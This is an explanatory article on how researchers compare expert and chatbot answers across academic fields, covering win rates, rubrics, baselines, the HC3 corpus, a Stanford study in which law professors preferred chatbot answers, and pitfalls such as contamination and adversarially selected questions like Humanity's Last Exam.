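# Comparing expert and chatbot answers across academic fields

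## What a side-by-side comparison measures

In a side-by-side comparison, a rater sees two answers to the same question and judges them against each other. The psychologist Louis Thurstone observed in 1927 that people are more reliable at telling two things apart than at scoring one thing alone (recounted in *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers have asked people to compare a chatbot's answer with one from a doctor, a lawyer or a scientist and say which is better.

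A language model is a computer program that has learned to predict how a text continues by training on a very large amount of text. A chatbot is a language model that people use by talking to it. A chatbot answer is whatever the chatbot generates in reply to a question. A human answer is one that a person wrote without AI help, and an expert answer is a human answer whose writer is qualified in the field.

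Take a question that a school pupil might ask: why does ice float on water? Suppose that a physicist writes this:

> Ice is less dense than liquid water. When water freezes, its molecules settle into an open lattice, so the same mass takes up roughly 9% more space.

And suppose that a chatbot generates this:

> Ice floats because it is less dense than liquid water. When water freezes, hydrogen bonds hold its molecules in an open, six-sided pattern, and the water expands. You can see this in a full bottle left in the freezer, which bulges or cracks. The same effect protects fish in winter. Water is densest at 0 °C, so ice forms at the top of a lake and the water underneath stays liquid.

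Everything in the physicist's answer is true. The chatbot answer has a mistake near the end: fresh water is densest at about 4 °C, and lakes freeze from the top because water colder than that stays above the slightly warmer water below. (The roles could as easily be reversed. Physicists make slips too.)

### Win rates, rubrics and baselines

If 20 science teachers each pick the answer they would rather give the pupil, and 13 pick the chatbot's, its win rate is 13/20, or 65%. *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) defines the term the same way, as the fraction of paired trials in which raters preferred a given source. A win rate doesn't measure how strongly raters preferred an answer, so all 13 teachers may have only slightly preferred the chatbot's. It also depends on the competing answer. The same chatbot answer would do worse against one from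 a physicist who had mentioned the freezer bottle.

A rubric is a list of written criteria, each scored separately. A rubric for the ice question might have four: the answer states that ice is less dense, it explains why, it contains no false statement, and a pupil would know all the words. The physicist's answer passes the first three and perhaps fails the last because it uses the word "lattice". The chatbot's answer fails only the third. Both would then score three out of four, and the totals alone would not show that one of them contains an error. Yang and colleagues describe a trade-off between rubrics and paired choices. A rubric provides a documented reason for every score but can miss any quality that its writer did not think to list. A paired choice can reflect qualities that specialists recognise but struggle to put into words, but it is hard to audit afterwards.

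The human baseline is the set of human answers that researchers compare with the chatbot's, together with the conditions under which people wrote them. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people the same tasks, instructions, response format and tools as the AI system. It also proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which is sensible for measuring ordinary human ability but too low a bar for claims about experts. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) requires anyone who calls a baseline "expert" to state the participants' domains of expertise.

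Researchers have no agreed threshold for who counts as an expert. *ExpertQA* (Malaviya, Lee and colleagues, 2023), a collection of 2,177 questions from specialists, required its experts to have formal education in their field and at least three years of work in it. Other researchers have used far looser definitions, so it helps to check how a study defines "expert" before relying on the term.

In research, "frontier model" usually means one of the most capable language models available at the date of the study, so a model loses the label as better ones appear. Salinas and colleagues apply it to two Google systems as of August 2025, when their human raters judged the answers, but they were already ranking newer systems when they published in May 2026. Californian law uses the term differently. A state act of September 2025 covers general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 computing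 operations, according to a law firm's summary, Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A model can still meet that test long after better ones have appeared.

### Four questions a study may be asking

Researchers may compare two answers to learn which one is more accurate, which one experts prefer, which one readers prefer, or how the texts differ. These are separate questions, and the ice answers show that their results can differ.

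The physicist's answer is more accurate, because only the chatbot's contains a false statement. A rater has to know about the 4 °C to notice it, and even knowledgeable raters disagree about errors. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared physicians with ChatGPT on real questions about medication, and evaluators at three levels of experience checked the same 70 chatbot answers. Beginner, advanced and expert evaluators found factual errors in 45.7%, 32.9% and 55.7% of them, respectively. Their agreement on which answers contained errors was 0.486 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Their agreement on which of two answers was better was 0.943, so preference was much easier to measure than accuracy in that study.

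Experts who choose between two answers are judging each answer as a whole. One teacher might reject the chatbot's reply to the pupil because of its mistake about lakes. Another might forgive the mistake, since the pupil asked about ice and the freezer bottle is a good illustration. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) measured how closely experts' preferences follow accuracy. Clinicians chose between two chatbot answers without knowing which model had written which, and also scored both for accuracy on a five-point scale. The study included no human answers. Across 5,164 choices, the preferred answer had a lower accuracy score than the rejected one in only 2.1% of cases, and a lower or equal score in 39.0%. Most of that 39.0% were ties, in which the clinician could only choose on other grounds.

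Elhassan and colleagues tried to predict the clinicians' choices from different features of the answers. Scores for accuracy and harmlessness gave a fit of 0.55, on a measure where 0 means that the features don't help predict the choices. Length, clarity and completeness gave 0.59. The paper classes the second group as surface features, but completeness doesn't seem to belong there, because a doctor who prefers the answer that leaves nothing out is judging its content.

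Readers without training in a subject can't mark a chatbot down for an error they don't recognize, and they may well like other things about its answer. In *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content—Until They Know It's AI* (2025), members of the public read answers to popular questions and generally preferred the AI's. Specialists may not have agreed. The clearest evidence that the two groups diverge comes from literary prose. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), expert judges chose the human passage for writing quality 82.7% of the time when the AI worked from a prompt alone, while lay judges chose it 44.0% of the time. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports the same split between 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 general readers. The gap may be smaller for factual questions, where taste matters less, but one group's preference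 still may not hold for the other.

A reader's preference for an answer also doesn't show that the answer helped. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) describes an experiment in which people judged whether claims were true, with AI advice written in several rhetorical styles. The style they liked best did not reliably improve their accuracy, and the style that helped most ranked in the middle of their preferences.

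The fourth question, how the answers differ as text, doesn't require judging which is better. The chatbot's answer about ice is nearly three times as long as the physicist's and addresses the pupil as "you". The physicist gives a percentage and softens it with "roughly", the kind of word that researchers count as a hedge. *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots* makes this type of comparison. The chatbots' replies to patients were longer and more detailed than the physicians', but the researchers state that they did not investigate whether the extra detail was correct.

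In practice, raters' judgements on the four questions affect one another. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reviews earlier work and lists features that raise ratings regardless of what raters are asked to judge. People overestimate how factual assertive answers are, and they prefer answers that agree with them. Automatic evaluators that imitate human judgement favour longer answers. A researcher who asks raters to judge accuracy may therefore get ratings that partly reflect style.

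### Why an answer key is not enough

The comparison uses raters because some questions have no single right answer. Marking both answers against a key would be simpler, and it would work for "At what temperature is fresh water densest?", but two historians can reach opposite conclusions about "Was the First World War avoidable?" and both deserve high marks. Salinas and colleagues make this point about history, philosophy and law. Some legal questions do have one right answer, such as what a court held in a given case, but much of law consists of weighing competing reasons and reaching a defensible position. Real-world outcomes can't replace the key either because, as Yang and colleagues note, a strong brief may lose on bad facts and a weak one may win because the law was plainly on its side.

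Open questions also arise outside the humanities. When Malaviya and colleagues asked specialists to label their own questions by type, the specialists marked only 444 of the 2,177 as having a single unambiguous answer. One of these was a law question about whether a court may ever consider illegally obtained evidence that points directly to the defendant's guilt. A physicist, however, asked for a proposed experiment to detect certain violations of symmetry between matter and antimatter, and no answer key could list all the good replies.

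Even where the facts are settled, answers differ in coverage. With an answer key for the ice question, both answers would get the mark for "ice is less dense", and the error about lakes would go unnoticed because the question was not about lakes. Answers also differ in caution. Asked whether a common painkiller is safe with blood pressure tablets, one doctor might say that it depends on the tablets, and another might first ask which ones the patient takes. An answer key has no entry for that kind of question, however well chosen. In *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots*, physicians' first replies were often a series of questions, while the chatbots tended to list possible explanations in order of likelihood.

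### The five fields

Comparisons of this kind fall into five broad fields: the physical sciences, the life sciences, health, the social sciences and the humanities. The boundaries vary from study to study. Salinas and colleagues put law with history and philosophy, though many universities place it with the social sciences. Psychology could go under social science or health, and computing and engineering fit none of the five well. Malaviya and colleagues use 32 fields, including music and architecture. The experiment on popular questions, registered as *Evaluating User Bias in Content Preference*, used questions from "five scientific fields", which may not be the same five.

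A result "for the humanities" may therefore rest on one subject, and subjects within a field can differ widely. Elhassan and colleagues divide health alone into 76 specialties. Clinicians scored 38.2% of chatbot answers in pathology as failing on accuracy or harmlessness, compared with 0.5% in endocrinology. An average over "health" would hide this gap, although the gap doesn't measure difficulty alone, because the specialties had different questions and partly different models.

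### An early example: the HC3 corpus

*How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first large collection of paired answers, the Human ChatGPT Comparison Corpus (HC3), in January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release. Its English part has 24,322 questions with 58,546 human and 26,903 ChatGPT answers, and its Chinese part has another 12,853 questions. The ChatGPT answers came from a GPT-3.5 model that OpenAI has long since replaced, so the results are not a guide to current systems.

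Asking experts to write new answers would have cost too much, so the team reused existing ones. The English answers came from a Reddit forum where people explain things as if to a five-year-old, from Wikipedia, and from existing collections of medical dialogues, investment advice and general questions. Reddit supplied 51,336 of them, or 88%, so the "human experts" in the paper's title were mostly Reddit users whose answers other users had voted up.

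Seventeen volunteers then took part in two kinds of test. Eight were "experts", meaning frequent users of ChatGPT, and nine had never heard of it. The first was a Turing test, which checks whether a machine's behaviour can pass for a person's. The frequent users identified the ChatGPT answer 90% of the time when they saw it beside a human answer in English. When shown one answer at a time, they were right 81% of the time and the newcomers 48%, about the same as guessing. In the helpfulness test, the frequent users imagined that they had asked the question themselves and chose the more useful answer. They chose ChatGPT's in 57% of English cases overall but in only 23% of the medical ones. Its medical answers averaged 210 words, against 93 for the human ones, and Guo and colleagues suspected that the length had counted against it.

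These tests were small, with about 30 questions from each source and two to five volunteers on each. A more serious problem with the helpfulness result is that people who can recognise ChatGPT nine times out of ten may be voting based on their opinion of ChatGPT rather than on the answer. No specialists judged the pairs and nobody scored them systematically for accuracy, so HC3 is stronger evidence of how the texts differed than of which answers were better.

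The volunteers also browsed the corpus and sent in more than 200 comments. They noticed that ChatGPT tended to define the central concept, proceed step by step and finish with a summary. It kept to the literal question, stayed neutral on sensitive topics and sometimes invented facts, including provisions of law that did not exist. People wandered off the subject, joked, used slang and showed their feelings in their punctuation. Their answers were shorter on average (143 words against 198) and used a wider vocabulary. Some of this surely reflects where the answers came from more than differences between people and ChatGPT. Slang and jokes are to be expected on Reddit, and the same people might have written quite differently for a patient or a student.

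## A complete example: contract law professors against two chatbots

In autumn 2024 Julian Nyarko, who teaches contract law at Stanford, gave his students a chatbot tutor. Someone had to monitor every exchange and step in when the tutor made a mistake, which happened fairly often. By the following summer he wanted to know whether chatbots had become good enough to leave unsupervised, he explains in *When AI Outperforms Law Professors*, a Stanford Law School interview. He, Salinas and their co-authors set up a side-by-side comparison. Their paper includes the questions, prompts and instructions in full, so a reader can follow the whole study.

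### Forty questions

The researchers invited all 60 professors who had taught contract law from one particular casebook (a textbook built around court decisions) in the previous four years. Sixteen of them, from 14 US law schools, completed every stage. Each submitted eight questions of the kind first-year students ask after class, with a short sample answer to each. The researchers then picked 40 questions, ten of each of four types.

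"Case or code" questions ask about the content of a court decision or statute, such as the facts of a dispute over a roofing job. Doctrine questions ask about a legal rule, such as whether a counteroffer ends the original offer. Hypotheticals ask how the law applies to invented facts. In one, someone promises $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race to Alcatraz and then, when the swimmers are halfway there, shouts through a bullhorn that the offer is off. Policy questions ask for the reasons behind the law, such as why contract law disfavours punitive damages.

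Salinas and colleagues chose law because so much of it is open to argument, but the professors labelled 24 of the 40 questions they submitted "clear answer", meaning one answer or a narrow range of compatible ones. Eight of the ten hypotheticals have this label, including the swimming race. In US law, a person generally can't withdraw such an offer once somebody has begun to do what the offer requires. The professors labelled only ten questions as ones where the law leaves the answer unclear. The study is therefore partly a test of whether people and chatbots get the law right, although nobody scored the answers separately for accuracy.

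### Writing the answers

Each professor answered ten questions that colleagues had submitted. They were asked to spend no more than about three minutes writing each answer and to avoid research where possible, and they could express uncertainty. They produced 153 answers, or almost four per question. For 14 of these, the professor ticked a box saying they didn't teach the topic or had needed to look something up.

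The researchers tested two Google chatbots because Google had made a documented effort to adapt its models for education. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered without reference material. NotebookLM runs largely on the same model but retrieves passages from documents the user supplies, in this case the casebook. The researchers used a system prompt, a standing instruction that a chatbot receives before the question, to tell both chatbots to act as a contracts professor in office hours and give brief, natural answers without bullet points or filler.

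In the prompt, the team also told the chatbots to write 50 to 108 words, ideally around 90, and to go up to 155 only if the question needed it. The team took these lengths from the sample answers that professors had submitted with their questions. The range covered the middle half of the samples, 90 was their approximate mean, and 155 was the length of the longest.

This was a loose form of length matching. About a quarter of the professors' samples had 50 words or fewer, while the prompt discouraged the chatbots from writing answers that short. Raters also saw different answers from the professors, written later under the three-minute guideline. Salinas and colleagues give no word counts for those answers or for the chatbots' final ones, even in the supplement. Stanford Law School's announcement, *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*, says that the team calibrated the chatbot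 answers to the length and structure of the human ones, but the paper documents only the instruction, not the result. Nyarko's description suggests that the chatbots wrote more. He found their answers more complete, with exceptions and exceptions to exceptions, while the professors' were often straight to the point.

### Choosing between them

Before the judging, the researchers standardised the answers' typography and formatting. They kept phrases such as "great question" because many professors had used them too. Nyarko says they deleted introductions in which a chatbot identified itself.

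The same 16 professors then rated the answers. On a website, they saw a question with two anonymous answers, placed left and right at random, and chose the one they would rather give to a student. They were to consider clarity, legal accuracy and usefulness for teaching, but to go with their overall judgement. They could also flag either or both answers as harmful to learning. Nobody rated their own answers.

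Raters could not declare a tie, even if the choice felt arbitrary. According to the instructions, this gets more information from each vote, and two equally good answers would split the votes roughly evenly anyway. Some evidence supports asking lawyers to choose this way. Yang and colleagues, from the same Stanford lab, compared paired choices with rubrics on demanding legal tasks, and Nyarko reports that the paired choices worked much better.

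In trial runs, a choice took about 45 seconds. The target was 150 choices per professor, and the median professor made 200. Together the professors made 2,918 choices, covering 754 different pairs of answers. Some of these comparisons were between the two chatbots, according to the methods section, although the paper's abstract describes them all as between a human and a chatbot. No pair contained two professors' answers, so a professor's win rate measures only how often their answers were chosen over a chatbot's.

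### Results

Nyarko had expected the chatbots to rank somewhere in the top third. They did considerably better than that.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | NotebookLM | Professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, human against chatbot | 75.92% | 74.75% | 24.67% |
| Case or code questions only | 77.17% | 76.80% | not given |
| Hypotheticals only | 74.24% | 72.69% | not given |
| Harm rate | 3.41% | 3.64% | 12.06% |

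The table shows the question types where the chatbots did best and worst, and doctrine and policy fall between them. A gap of three or four points is small, so the chatbots' advantage didn't depend on questions that reward memory. Win rates also didn't differ significantly between the professors' labels, but the smallest unclear group had only three questions, so the study could easily have missed a difference.

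Individual professors' results varied widely around the average. The least successful won 2.96% of their comparisons and the most successful won 51.15%, about level with the chatbots. Salinas and colleagues also fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from all the comparisons. The model ranked Gemini first, the best professor second and NotebookLM third. By this measure, a student who can ask the best professor would gain little from the chatbots, while a student of the lowest-ranked professor might gain a lot.

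The professors differed less as raters. All 16 chose the chatbot's answer more often than the human's, and the lowest rate for any professor was 56%, so a few enthusiasts can't account for the result.

The harm rate is the share of raters who flagged an answer, averaged over all of a writer's answers. Individual professors' rates ranged from 1.00% to 39.75%, and the two chatbots' combined rate was 3.53%. Some professors did better than either chatbot, but the difference between the chatbots and the average professor is far too large to be chance. A flag records one rater's opinion that an answer would hinder learning, and flagging was optional, so a harm rate of 3.53% doesn't mean that 96% of the chatbot answers were legally correct.

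NotebookLM's performance surprised the researchers. Although it had the casebook, it won only 40.36% of its comparisons with plain Gemini, and only 42.07% on questions that the casebook could answer. Salinas and colleagues suggest that Gemini may already handle first-year contract law well enough without the casebook, or that the relevant passage may be hard to pick out of a whole textbook. They didn't test either explanation.

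### Did the professors share a standard?

If raters merely follow private tastes, a win rate measures popularity more than quality. Salinas and colleagues therefore measured how often two professors made the same choice when shown the same pair of answers, one from Gemini and one from a colleague. On average, they agreed 77% of the time on policy questions, 68% on case or code questions and about 65% on the other two types. Agreement was usually well above the minimum possible given the chatbot's win rate, so the researchers concluded that the professors were applying a common professional standard.

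That comparison is weaker than it looks, because both numbers come from the same votes and observed agreement can never fall below the minimum. The paper's minimum is |1 − 2*p*|, where *p* is the share of raters who choose the chatbot. If four professors split two against two, *p* is 0.5 and the minimum is zero. But four people form six pairs, and in two of those pairs both people made the same choice, so observed agreement is one third. Even this split, which is as little consensus as four people can have, comes out above the minimum.

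A more demanding benchmark is the agreement that would arise if every professor independently chose Gemini with the same probability on every pair. Gemini's overall win rate was 75.92%, so two professors would agree by chance 0.7592² + 0.2408² of the time, or about 63%. This is a rough guide, since the win rate varied a little by type of question. Agreement was barely above 63% on hypotheticals and doctrine, slightly above it on case or code questions, and clearly above it on policy questions. The policy result is odd, because those questions are the most open-ended of the four types.

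Other evidence in the paper suggests that the professors shared a standard. They chose a human answer more often when the other raters had also favoured it, which wouldn't happen if their tastes were unrelated. Salinas and colleagues also checked whether the best writers were harder to impress, since a strong teacher might notice flaws that others miss. They found no clear trend, though 16 people are too few to rule out a modest one.

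### Length and style

To test whether the professors simply liked how the chatbots wrote, Salinas and colleagues measured seven features of each answer that a computer can count without understanding the content: length, organisation, nuance in reasoning, references to legal authority, confidence of tone, readability and teaching support. They then used the differences in these features between two answers to predict which one a professor would choose.

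Length was the strongest predictor of which answer professors chose. Its coefficient of 0.634 means that an answer one standard deviation longer than the other, on a logarithmic scale, would be chosen about 65% of the time if the two were otherwise equal. Readability and teaching support had negative coefficients, so professors tended to choose answers that were harder to read and had fewer questions and prompts for the student. Confidence of tone made no significant difference, which is some evidence against the common suspicion that chatbot answers are preferred because they sound confident.

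The researchers next used the seven features to predict how often each chatbot would win. The chatbots consistently won more often than predicted, most noticeably where their predicted chance of winning was lowest. Salinas and colleagues conclude that the features explain part of the preference and that content plausibly explains the rest.

This is reasonable but not conclusive. The unexplained part may include matters of style that the seven features miss, such as smooth phrasing or the absence of typing errors. Adjusting for length can also remove some of the substance, because an answer that covers an important exception needs more words than one that leaves it out. The regression can't distinguish a preference for long answers from a preference for thorough ones. A better test would compare answers of nearly equal length. The 754 pairs probably include some that qualify, but the paper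 doesn't report such a comparison.

### Ranking newer models

The professors had time to rate only two systems, both of which were soon out of date. To cover others, the researchers used an LLM judge, Meta's Llama-4 Maverick, with instructions similar to the professors'. They first checked its choices on pairs the professors had already rated. It agreed with the majority about as often as the most typical professor did.

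The LLM judge then decided 42,652 comparisons involving 11 AI systems and the human answers. Claude Opus 4.7 came first, followed by ChatGPT 5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the professors came last. Nyarko says the gap between AI and professors widens as models improve, which is broadly right, although the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked below Gemini 2.5 Pro. A commercial tutoring product built on Gemini 2.5 Pro also did worse than the plain model, as NotebookLM had.

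These rankings deserve less trust than the professors' own choices. The check covered only answers from professors, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, so we don't know whether the LLM judge would agree with professors about Claude or ChatGPT. Salinas and colleagues acknowledge the known bias towards longer answers and are reasonably confident in the overall pattern, but not in the order of systems with similar results. The education commentator Wally Boston gives similar advice in *The Uncomfortable Lesson of “Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers”*.

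### Who took part

The 16 volunteers weren't typical of the 60 professors the team invited. Among them, 38% taught at one of the 14 top-ranked law schools, compared with 22% of all those invited. They were also more likely to have tenure (94% against 83%) and less likely to be women (25% against 33%). Salinas and colleagues say they can't tell how far the standard they measured extends to other law teachers. These figures give no reason to think the volunteers were unusually weak professors, but the team had no data on traits that matter more here, such as their attitudes to AI.

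The raters also seem to be co-authors of the paper. Besides five researchers at Stanford, it lists 16 law professors from 14 schools, matching the number of participants and their schools. The contribution notes in the version that Salinas and colleagues posted with the University of California credit one of these professors with helping to conceive the study and another with helping to draft the paper. Salinas and colleagues declare no competing interests and no external funding. But the raters knew the study's purpose, so its fairness depends heavily on whether they could recognise a chatbot's answer. Nyarko says none of them reported being able to, though he accepts that he can't rule it out. He adds that any bias against AI was evidently too weak to change the outcome, but his reply doesn't address a bias in favour of AI, which would be the more serious problem.

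### Hurried answers

The study's most important limitation is probably its human baseline. When writing the sample answers, professors were told to imagine a long line of waiting students and a faculty meeting to get to. They had about three minutes for each answer that raters saw. A chatbot can write 90 polished words in seconds, so the same brief is much easier for it to meet. NotebookLM also had access to the casebook, while the professors were supposed to avoid looking things up.

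Salinas and colleagues reply that these conditions are realistic, because students ask questions in office hours and professors answer them without research. They also used the chatbots with default settings and little tuning, so they regard their estimates of chatbot quality as conservative. When they removed the 14 answers on unfamiliar or researched topics, the results barely changed. Plain Gemini won without the casebook, so access to the book can't account for the gap.

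These replies answer the objections about unfamiliar topics and reference material better than the objection about haste. No professor had half an hour per answer, so the study can't show how much of the gap would remain with that much time. The office-hours setting also isn't entirely realistic. As Wally Boston points out, a professor in an office talks and can ask what the student is confused about. The result is good evidence that a chatbot's short written answer beats one a professor types in three minutes, but much weaker evidence about what professors know or how well they could explain it.

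The result also may not carry over to other legal subjects. Nyarko sees little in the study that is specific to contracts and is cautiously optimistic that other areas of law would look similar. But he also mentions an earlier study on intellectual property by his colleague Lisa Ouellette, in which chatbots did less well. The two studies differed in design, so the subject may not be the reason.

### Preference and learning

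The ABA Journal reported the finding under the headline *Artificial intelligence is better tutor than law profs, new study finds*, and Scottish Legal News used the headline *Invitation to cheat*. The study involved no tutoring and no students, and the answers that professors preferred may not be the ones students would learn the most from. For example, the professors disliked answers with more questions and prompts, which teachers often use to make students think for themselves.

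Salinas and colleagues make the same distinction and call for randomised trials in real courses. Nyarko says he would next like to give some classes an AI tutor and compare their later performance with that of classes without one. He also describes an experiment in which students who had AI help with one problem gave up sooner on the next, when nobody had help. He is therefore happy for students to ask a chatbot short questions but wouldn't suggest using one for homework. In the university's announcement, he said the team was "not advocating for wholesale adoption of AI tutors".

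Wally Boston raises a different concern about teaching. A chatbot that reliably gives the profession's standard view may be excellent for clearing up confusion, but some of the best teaching comes from a professor who rejects that view. If every student got the same good answer, law classes might become more alike. A side-by-side comparison can't detect this, because raters see one pair at a time and would have to compare many answers to notice the sameness.

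## Choosing questions from each field

The contract law professors wrote their own questions, all for one first-year course. A researcher comparing physics with history needs questions from both fields, and the choice of questions can determine much of the result. Most questions come from public forums, logs of real users' queries, exams, or experts who write them for the study.

### Forums, logs and examinations

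Forums are the cheapest source, because the questions already have human answers. HC3 drew mostly on Reddit, and the experiment on popular questions used 25 from Quora and Stack Overflow. The people who posted these questions wanted to know the answers, which isn't true of every test question. But a question usually becomes popular because many readers understand it and enjoy the replies, so a sample of popular questions will contain few that only a specialist would ask, and a win rate on them is of little use to a working chemist.

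The chatbot may also have been trained on the forum's answers. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the web, and when that text includes a test question and its answer, researchers call the problem contamination. A popular forum answer is especially likely to be in the training data because other sites copy and quote it. The chatbot may then generate a polished version of the same answer it is being compared with. For a question like why ice floats, one forum thread makes little difference because thousands of pages explain it. Contamination is more serious for an obscure question with a single good answer online, since the chatbot might not have been able to answer it without that thread.

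Outsiders can rarely check for contamination directly, because most developers don't publish their training data. The safest precaution is to use questions written after the chatbot's training ended. Another is to search the web for each question. Scale AI, a data company that helped build a set of very hard questions called Humanity's Last Exam, used chatbots with web search to find questions whose answers might be online. People then checked those questions, removed the ones that were easy to find, and replaced some of them from a backup pool. A search can't rule out contamination, because a page may have disappeared from the web after a developer copied it. But it helps show whether a chatbot that searches the web while answering, as many now do, could find the original thread.

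Logs of what people type into a chatbot or search engine come closest to ordinary use and preserve its proportions. But companies hold most of these logs, and the queries can be very private. Malaviya and colleagues say that they simulated experts' queries because they couldn't get real ones. Logged queries can also be hard to judge, because a rater who sees "safe with ibuprofen?" doesn't know which medicine the person meant. Malaviya and colleagues point out that vague questions have caused trouble in research collections built from search queries and forums. A small random sample of a log might also contain no philosophy questions, so it would suit a study of typical users better than a study of five fields.

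Exam questions reflect what teachers think students should know. They usually come with an answer key, and they cover subjects rarely discussed on forums. *SuperGPQA*, a test of graduate-level knowledge, covers 285 disciplines, including parts of agriculture and light industry. But past papers and their solutions are widely available online, so contamination is a concern here too. Many exam questions also have one short correct answer, so raters have little to compare.

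### Asking experts to write questions

New questions from experts are less likely to have appeared in the chatbot's training data, and they let a researcher decide how many to collect from each field. But these questions are less representative of what the public asks, and an expert may write one to show off a favourite topic or to make the chatbot fail.

ExpertQA, a collection that Malaviya and colleagues published in 2023, shows how to recruit across many fields at once. The team found experts on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and asked each for five questions they had met at work or were curious about. The questions were supposed to be hard enough that no single web page would answer them completely. The team then removed any that were incoherent or off topic. The final collection includes questions from 524 people. Later, 92% of them came back to check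 chatbot answers to their own questions, so the paper reports 484 participants.

The experts labeled their questions using seven types. Hypothetical scenarios were by far the most common, with 853 questions, followed by open-ended questions, with 528. Requests for a summary, advice, an opinion or a list of resources were rarer. These counts are weak evidence of what experts want to know, because Malaviya and colleagues required at least two of each person's five questions to be scenarios. Scenarios make up 39% of the collection, close to the 40% minimum set by that rule. The mix of types also affects the results. The chatbots of 2023 did clearly worse on requests for a list of resources than on other types, so they would have looked worse if the collection had included more of those requests.

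Malaviya and colleagues acknowledge that the questions in ExpertQA may not match a natural distribution of queries. Their experts were English speakers, mainly in Europe, the Americas and Africa. The 32 fields have 68 questions each on average, but medicine and law supply a large share. The experts corrected chatbot answers but wrote none from scratch, so anyone who wants a human baseline still has to collect one.

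In a much smaller survey from the same year, *Credible Without Credit*, Peskoff and Stewart (2023) asked ten experts for five common and five niche questions each, on subjects from quantum information to ballroom dance. The experts then rated answers from ChatGPT and a rival, YouChat, on five-point scales. For accuracy, 111 of the 200 answers got one of the top two scores and 38 got one of the bottom two. Answers to niche questions scored only 0.16 points lower than answers to common ones, which surprised the researchers.

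That small difference doesn't show that the chatbots knew specialised material almost as well as basic material. The ten experts came from the researchers' own networks, and each decided what counted as niche. They also marked to different standards. One expert gave ChatGPT 1 out of 5 for answering that the opera singer Maria Callas was not American but was born in New York, and gave YouChat 2 for answering that she was American. Other experts gave a 4 to answers they called basic.

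The common and niche questions also differed in whether they asked for facts or judgement. The opera expert's common questions included which version of *Tannhäuser* is best, a matter of taste, while a niche one asked for the historical reason Rossini stopped composing operas at 37. In quantum information, a common question asked for facts about what speedups quantum computers can achieve, and a niche one asked for a judgement on which hardware is best. If chatbots answer one kind of question better than the other, any effect of difficulty would be harder to detect.

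### Questions chosen because chatbots failed them

Some researchers collect questions that chatbots get wrong. The best-known collection is *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Contributors proposed questions at the edge of expert knowledge, and the organisers tried each one on several frontier models. A question with an exact answer went forward only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could go forward if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed this test, and the organisers kept 2,500 of them.

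Early scores were low, which Phan and colleagues say was partly by design. *AI is failing ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) reports that GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and OpenAI's o1 8%. Meanwhile, models were scoring above 90% on MMLU, an older and widely used test, as the organisers note in the version published in Nature, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026).

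To see why the low scores couldn't show how models do on ordinary questions, suppose that one chatbot answers 9,000 out of 10,000 questions correctly and another answers only 5,000. Make a test for each from the questions it got wrong. Both will score close to zero, although the first is far better. (They may not score exactly zero, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently on a second attempt.)

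Later models were not used to choose the questions, so their scores could rise. Riemer and Peter report that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had reached 38.3% by January 2026, and Neuroscience News' *Humanity’s Last Exam* described the best models of early 2026 as struggling to pass 50%. Riemer and Peter attribute the rise to developers tuning their models to the test. That may explain some of the rise, but models were also improving quickly on other tasks. Either way, the 38% was scored on questions that models of 2024 had failed. On the elementary tasks in *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time, though neither test is a random sample of what people ask.

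Keeping only the questions that a model fails also keeps many questions whose answer key is wrong, because a model that answers one of these correctly is marked as having failed. Suppose that 300 of 10,000 proposed questions have a wrong key, and that a model correctly answers 90% of the other 9,700. It will fail 970 sound questions and nearly all 300 faulty ones. The share of faulty questions therefore rises from 3% of the original pool to about 24% of what remains.

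FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for searching research literature, found that about 29% of the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam had wrong or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check the answer in full. The organisers later did their own check and estimated the error rate at 18%.

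In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. They passed only 668 without changes, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain, which doesn't mean those questions are wrong. Eight models scored an average of 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised set, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer had been wrong. The team works for Alibaba, which develops its own models, but the large gain on the faulty questions suggests that the exam had often marked correct answers as wrong.

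The same bias can enter a side-by-side comparison on a smaller scale. If a professor tries out questions on a chatbot and submits the ones it answers badly, the human answers will have an advantage unrelated to the writers' ability. Dropping questions that the experts found too hard would favour the chatbot. Researchers should therefore settle the list of questions before they see any answers, unless they only want to find out where chatbots fail.

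### Separating the field from the type of question

Suppose that a chatbot wins 80% of comparisons on calculations and 50% on essay questions, in both physics and history. A researcher asks physicists and historians for ten typical questions each. The physicists send nine calculations and one essay question, while the historians send nine essay questions and one calculation, perhaps about what a medieval wage would buy. The chatbot's expected win rate is then 77% in physics and 53% in history. The whole gap of 24 points comes from the type of question, but the researcher might conclude that chatbots are much better at physics. With five questions of each type, the expected win rate would be 65% in both fields.

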